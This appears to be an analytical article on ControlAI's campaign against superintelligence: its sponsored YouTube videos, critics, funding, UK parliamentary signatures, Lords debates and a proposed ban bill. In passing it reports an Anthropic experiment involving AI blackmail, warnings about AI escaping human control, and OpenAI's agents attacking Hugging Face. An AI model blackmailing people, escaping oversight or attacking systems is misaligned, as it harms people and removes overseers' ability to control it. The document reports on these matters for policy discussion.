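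Two of Brown's other points are useful corrections. Brown cites a report that the organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, rebuked OpenAI over its claim to a gold-medal result. OpenAI's model did not win an official medal, though the rebuke is no evidence that it failed to solve the problems. Brown also points out that Anthropic had switched off Claude's safeguards for the biological weapons test, which viewers needed to know to judge how dangerous the public version was. Testing without safeguards is still sensible, because a thief or a determined user might get round them.

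Brown also faults SciShow for ignoring a second warning, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations as risks, but does not mention extinction. Brown names 11 Nobel Prize winners who signed this call but not the 2023 statement. Mentioning the call would have given viewers a fuller picture. But the call does not support Brown's view that talk of superintelligence is hype, since it begins by warning that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities".

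fromjason.xyz goes further and says that the 2023 statement is not the one that several Nobel laureates signed. That is wrong. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both signed it, and both won Nobel Prizes in 2024.

Viewers who discussed Brown's video online were divided. One disliked both Green and the atomic comparison but still called the rebuttal disingenuous, because it supported a serious accusation of lying mostly with Brown's own opinion of how fast AI is improving. That viewer did not feel misled by the missing second statement. Another thought that the SciShow script was bad and that Brown's video repeated some of its mistakes. Others agreed with Brown that language models can never lead to human-level intelligence.

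The longest argument was over whether anybody understands how AI works. One side said the designs are public and well documented. The other replied that engineers understand each part but cannot trace how a trillion parts together turn a request into a picture of a penguin. Both points are right, but only the second is relevant to whether people can control what a model does.

### What the presenters believe

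In a statement to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Green took all the points of view seriously but leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and acknowledged being a very optimistic person. Green wants viewers to hear a range of opinions and mentioned unsponsored interviews with Senator Bernie Sanders, critics of AI companies' hype, and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction from superintelligence.

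That is a reasonable policy for a science communicator, but it fits poorly with a sponsored episode, because ControlAI uses creators for their audiences' trust. Viewers can learn from a credit who paid, but not whether the presenter finds the argument convincing.

Creators without technical knowledge also depend on their guests to get the facts right. In 2026 a science YouTuber who had earlier sent viewers to ControlAI interviewed Miotti. The host admitted to knowing little about technology and having no settled position. When Miotti brought up the 2023 statement, the host said its warning seemed to be "something resembling a consensus among the field". Miotti did not correct this, although many AI researchers think the chance of extinction is low.

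### Propaganda for the industry, or against it?

Brown suspects ControlAI of acting as "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". The argument for this, made on fromjason.xyz, is that fear of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now and leads to licensing laws that would eliminate the free, open models competing with OpenAI and Anthropic. ControlAI invites some of this suspicion by featuring company heads so prominently among its witnesses and saying so little about its donors.

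Miotti answers in the interview that a ban would cost the companies much of their value. If Apple announced that it was building nuclear weapons, Miotti says, nobody would dismiss it as publicity for the next iPhone. Miotti also accepts that job losses and manipulation on social media are real problems, and thinks only AI companies gain when campaigners fight over which danger comes first. The argument about value is persuasive in ControlAI's case, because licensing could protect the leading companies from competition but a ban would stop their main project. Some executives may still exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful.

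Parts of the industry do not treat groups like ControlAI as allies. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump have given money to super PACs, American political funds that can spend without limit. These funds call the AI safety community "doomers" and accuse it of holding back American progress and promoting rules that favour Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. After someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the doomers' rhetoric. An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is not a ControlAI publication.

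### The deepfakes campaign

Someone who helps run LessWrong, and who had praised the Rational Animations film, accused ControlAI of stirring up anger about deepfakes in bad faith. The commenter said ControlAI did not really think deepfakes were worth banning and wanted the ban because it would slow AI down. The commenter worried that viewers who went on to ControlAI's other material and later found this out would feel used and be harder to persuade about the risk of extinction.

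Miotti and colleagues reject the idea in a footnote to their later fundraising post. They call the campaign "a sincere effort" and say that deepfakes need legislation and that they are proud of what they achieved. They attribute the change of subject to clearer thinking about what would prevent extinction.

The commenter offered no document or inside account to support the charge, and ControlAI has an interest in denying it. ControlAI stopped campaigning against deepfakes in 2024, which is consistent with the charge being true or false. A group can also believe that deepfakes are harmful and be glad that a law against them would slow AI, which would be dishonest only if it hid the second motive. The suspicion may matter less now that ControlAI openly says it aims to stop superintelligence.

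### Money on both sides

ControlAI is one of several groups paying for videos about AI risk. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. Creators also have their own reasons to make the warnings lurid. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told an audience of creators that a video about an Anthropic experiment had flopped until Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper. The video went on to reach 10 million views.

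Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a non-profit that works on fairness and accountability in AI, thinks the money going to the opposing camps has polarised the field. Hickok told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it, just as AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. This is a particular problem for ControlAI, because its plan depends on politicians of all parties seeing extinction as a shared concern.

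The view counts support Miotti's case for working with creators. ControlAI could not have reached a mass audience through its own channel. Hickok's worry applies as much to money spent on adverts or lobbyists as to money paid to YouTubers.

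## From viewers to the UK Parliament

ControlAI reaches UK lawmakers in two ways. Its videos prompt viewers to write to their own representatives, and, separately, a small team of its advisers asks parliamentarians for private meetings. Both approaches aim to get politicians to sign ControlAI's campaign statement, so one can estimate how many signatures each has produced.

### From a video to an MP's inbox

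The link in a video leads to the campaign site, where a button opens a tool for writing to a lawmaker. In the UK, ControlAI invites people to use the tool to tell their MP about their concerns and to call for a law prohibiting superintelligence. People who join the mailing list get further requests to act.

ControlAI reports about 180,000 subscribers and says 30,000 people have sent more than 200,000 messages, mostly in the US. The average is nearly seven messages per sender, probably in part because people are asked more than once and because most American voters have two senators and a representative to write to. The totals do not show how many people came from a video rather than an advert or a friend.

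The best figures for the UK are in an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who compare ways of doing good. They put the mailing list at more than 200,000 subscribers in May 2026, about a quarter of them in the UK. UK subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, or roughly one for every five UK subscribers. Both evaluators disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They also disclose that ControlAI could comment on their draft.

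### Cold approaches and private briefings

In the second route, about three advisers contact parliamentarians they don't know, ask for a meeting, explain the risk of extinction and ask for a signature. According to the evaluation, they began with no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, they had 125 signatories: 93 at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

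Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when their meeting began, 48.5% signed. Even if each of the 160 meetings had been with a different undecided politician, that rate would give only about 78 signatures. So about 47 people must have signed by email or before their meeting. Some may have answered a cold email from ControlAI, and others may have heard about the campaign from a colleague or constituent.

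ControlAI's advisers say several staffers and MPs told them early on that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but the advisers kept it. They found that a politician's party made little difference to how a meeting went. It mattered more whether the person had studied computer science, had worked on problems that need many countries to cooperate, or had a child working in tech. One parliamentarian stopped a briefing halfway to ask what a single lawmaker could do, and the advisers now bring up practical next steps sooner. They also recommend accepting a coffee when offered, because a visitor who hurries through the talking points looks like a salesperson. This account comes from the advisers, and the half who did not sign might describe the meetings differently.

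### How many signatures the emails produced

lgonza and the co-author credit the UK emails with 5 to 10 of the 125 signatures, or 4 to 8%. That works out at one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The evaluators took their data on ControlAI from its impact report, its website and conversations with its staff, and they don't explain how anyone arrived at this particular number. It is presumably the staff's judgement about which politicians signed because constituents had written to them.

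The estimate could easily be too low. An MP who has had twenty emails about superintelligence may be readier to accept a meeting, and if that MP then signs, the signature is credited to the briefing. Emails may also make the subject seem less eccentric to an MP who later hears about it from a colleague. But the estimate could also be too high, since some of the 5 to 10 might have signed after a briefing anyway. Asking the signatories why they signed would be a better test than guessing.

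The timing suggests that UK lawmakers signed on mainly because of the briefings. ControlAI's advisers had briefed more than 70 lawmakers by May 2025, four months before its main campaign video came out, and the evaluators say the emailing grew mostly in the second half of that year. Most of the messages have also gone to American lawmakers, while the large signed coalition is British. This comparison is weaker evidence, because ControlAI started later in the US and has fewer people briefing lawmakers there.

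### A fast campaign, depending on who counts

The evaluators compared ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns and ranked it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. They chose well-known, fairly successful campaigns, so the comparison is demanding. But they counted peers and members of the devolved legislatures in ControlAI's total, while some of the other campaigns recruited only MPs. The table uses their figures to compare MPs alone, assuming that half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories are MPs.

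| Campaign | Aim | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | binding regulation of powerful AI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge | a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | a binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

By this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. Its pace may also overstate its success a little, because a campaign usually wins its easiest supporters first. The evaluators count from December, but ControlAI says on its website that the briefings began in November 2024, and its advisers have mentioned September.

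The evaluators have a good answer to some of this. Parliament had already passed a climate law and adopted a net zero target when Zero Hour began, and polls showed 61% of the public in favour of an EU referendum before the People's Pledge existed. ControlAI, by contrast, had to explain an unfamiliar danger. The 412 MPs in the Big Ask had only signed an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that commits them to little.

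The Big Ask is still an encouraging precedent for reaching MPs through viewers. Friends of the Earth got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and the campaign ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI's 10,000 UK emails are far fewer, so they are a poor guide to what a much larger number could do.

### What the signatories signed

In ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. They welcome specialised AI for science and medicine, but add that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." They want the UK to gain the benefits and limit the risks by keeping its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

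The statement does not mention a ban. Labour had promised rules of this kind in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy. The evaluators class the statement as a "high" commitment, which seems generous, although signing a statement that uses the word "extinction" carries some risk of ridicule.

A viewer who uses ControlAI's tool asks their MP for a ban, but the MP can respond by signing a milder statement. ControlAI's advisers treat the statement as a first step. They wanted politicians to understand the problem before discussing the remedy, and they now argue for a ban more directly in their meetings. This approach isn't underhand, since the statement is short and public. But ControlAI also describes the signatories as supporters of its campaign, on a page that calls for a ban, so a reader could assume they all support one.

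A signature shows that a politician wants legally enforceable rules and is willing to be publicly associated with a warning about extinction. Some signatories have gone further. In January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, Lord Goldsmith and Baroness Foster all called for a prohibition, though Goldsmith would lift it once people know how to control superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath and the Bishop of Hereford backed an international moratorium.

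More joined them in September, when over 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban. Stan reports that 15 of them were former ministers. John McDonnell, the Labour MP, and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, signed both the letter and the campaign statement. Over 70 is a large number compared with the 93 Westminster signatories in May, so support for a ban extends beyond a few enthusiasts, although some people may have signed only the letter.

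Other signatories want something different. Baroness Berger, who speaks for the campaign in the press, told Fortune that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, "guardrails", and serious investment in British AI (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). She did not mention a ban there. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, asked in a January speech for a shared definition of human-level AI and better coordination of global standards.

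### Two debates in the Lords

The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the campaign. The House of Lords then held two debates within a month. Lord Fairfax opened the first, on 8 January 2026, by thanking ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He then asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international ban (Hansard, republished by Parallel Parliament, 2026).

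Lord Leong, answering for the government, accepted none of the three. He said existing regulators should control most AI at the point of use, and doubted that one bill could cover everything. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat and another signatory, asked whether this let the developers of general-purpose AI avoid regulation. Leong replied that the government was still consulting on the level at which to regulate.

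The second debate, on 29 January, was about an international moratorium. Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked ControlAI (Hansard, via Parallel Parliament, 2026). Clement-Jones said that "no method exists to contain or control smarter-than-human AI systems", almost the same words as on ControlAI's home page in August. ControlAI had evidently supplied some of the arguments as well as encouragement.

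Several peers argued against a moratorium. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought it unenforceable and preferred an ethics commission. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought it highly desirable but saw no chance of it while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham, also a Conservative, said that superintelligence would be easier to build in secret than nuclear weapons, so a one-sided moratorium might give the lead to North Korea or al-Qaeda. That objection applies less to the international agreement Hunt was asking for than to a British ban that takes effect before any treaty.

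Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, did not promise a moratorium and would not speculate about legislation. She described the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and argued that Britain would be safest as a leader in developing and using AI. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) described this as a way of dismissing the proposal. On 3 February, Berger asked when superintelligence might arrive, and Leong told the Lords that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to the Hansard text on Parallel Parliament (2026).

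ControlAI deserves some credit for these debates, since the peers who opened them said so. But some of the interest behind them had other sources. Fairfax had first spoken about the subject in the Lords as a hereditary peer in his twenties, and Clement-Jones had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years. Fairfax also based the question for the first debate on a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that escape human control.

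### A "kill switch" and a bill

On 18 March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs who supported ControlAI proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input, and eleven MPs co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

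The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May, and it is unclear whether MPs have voted on it since. The bill was still before Parliament on 30 November. The government then promised to pass it and to add its own amendment about reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. It did not mention a power to shut down AI.

In a second and far more ambitious attempt, Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to ban superintelligence, using a procedure that gives a backbench MP ten minutes to make the case for a new law. TIME's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covered it alongside Senator Sanders's American bill. ControlAI wrote Sobel's bill, according to both *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, from the law firm news service Out-Law, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

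ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The campaign site similarly defines superintelligence by its power. Intentionally or recklessly developing such a system would carry a sentence of up to life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

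The draft would also require ministers to list four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. Anyone who set out to improve an AI's ability to do one of these on its own could count as helping to develop superintelligence.

The draft would make automating AI research a separate crime if the AI has "material autonomy", meaning that it influences the aims or methods of the research and no human has specified or approved them before each important stage. This is more precise than the American bill, which does not define recursive self-improvement. Companies whose researchers approve every stage could continue, but the rule might also encourage them to have someone approve thousands of decisions that nobody has time to examine.

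The bill has little chance of becoming law. Out-Law notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely pass, because they lack parliamentary time and government support, and the government opposed this one within days. The Commons scheduled the next stage, the second reading, for 13 November. Such bills can still draw attention to a subject. Mansfield (2026) reports in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and signatory, planned to use a Commons debate to call for binding rules, limits on superintelligence and an international agreement.

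### Burnham's call for human control

Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by the autumn ministers wanted Britain to lead the world on AI regulation but could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover. Ministers were also hearing demands that had little to do with extinction. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, asked for a single AI regulator and protections across the whole supply chain in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), published six days after Sobel introduced the ban.

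On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, gives four principles for an international agreement: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" along these lines during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

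The signatories of the September letter had asked Burnham to use that presidency to seek an international agreement, so they got part of what they wanted, but not the ban. If ControlAI is right that nobody can control a superintelligence, Burnham's principle would forbid building one, but he did not draw that conclusion.

Evidence that ControlAI influenced the speech is hard to find. Burnham's office attributes the warning about self-improving AI to recent conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and does not mention ControlAI. The group had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May, apparently before Burnham took over, but has otherwise had little access to ministers. lgonza and the co-author found about one ministerial meeting for ControlAI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with at least 530 for the AI industry and its allies.

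Events had also changed the politics. The bill, the September letter and Burnham's speech all came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The coalition of 125 already existed by then, so the attack cannot explain those signatures. Berger complained in July about how little news coverage the attack had received, and Sobel called that summer's events "an early warning shot". In November, Burnham was dealing with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and suspected from its speed and nature that AI tools had made it possible.

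ControlAI's earlier work probably mattered most because it helped MPs act once the danger was in the news. MPs had a draft bill, colleagues who had already signed a statement and a group ready to brief them. A government under pressure from its own experts might have made the same speech without any of that.
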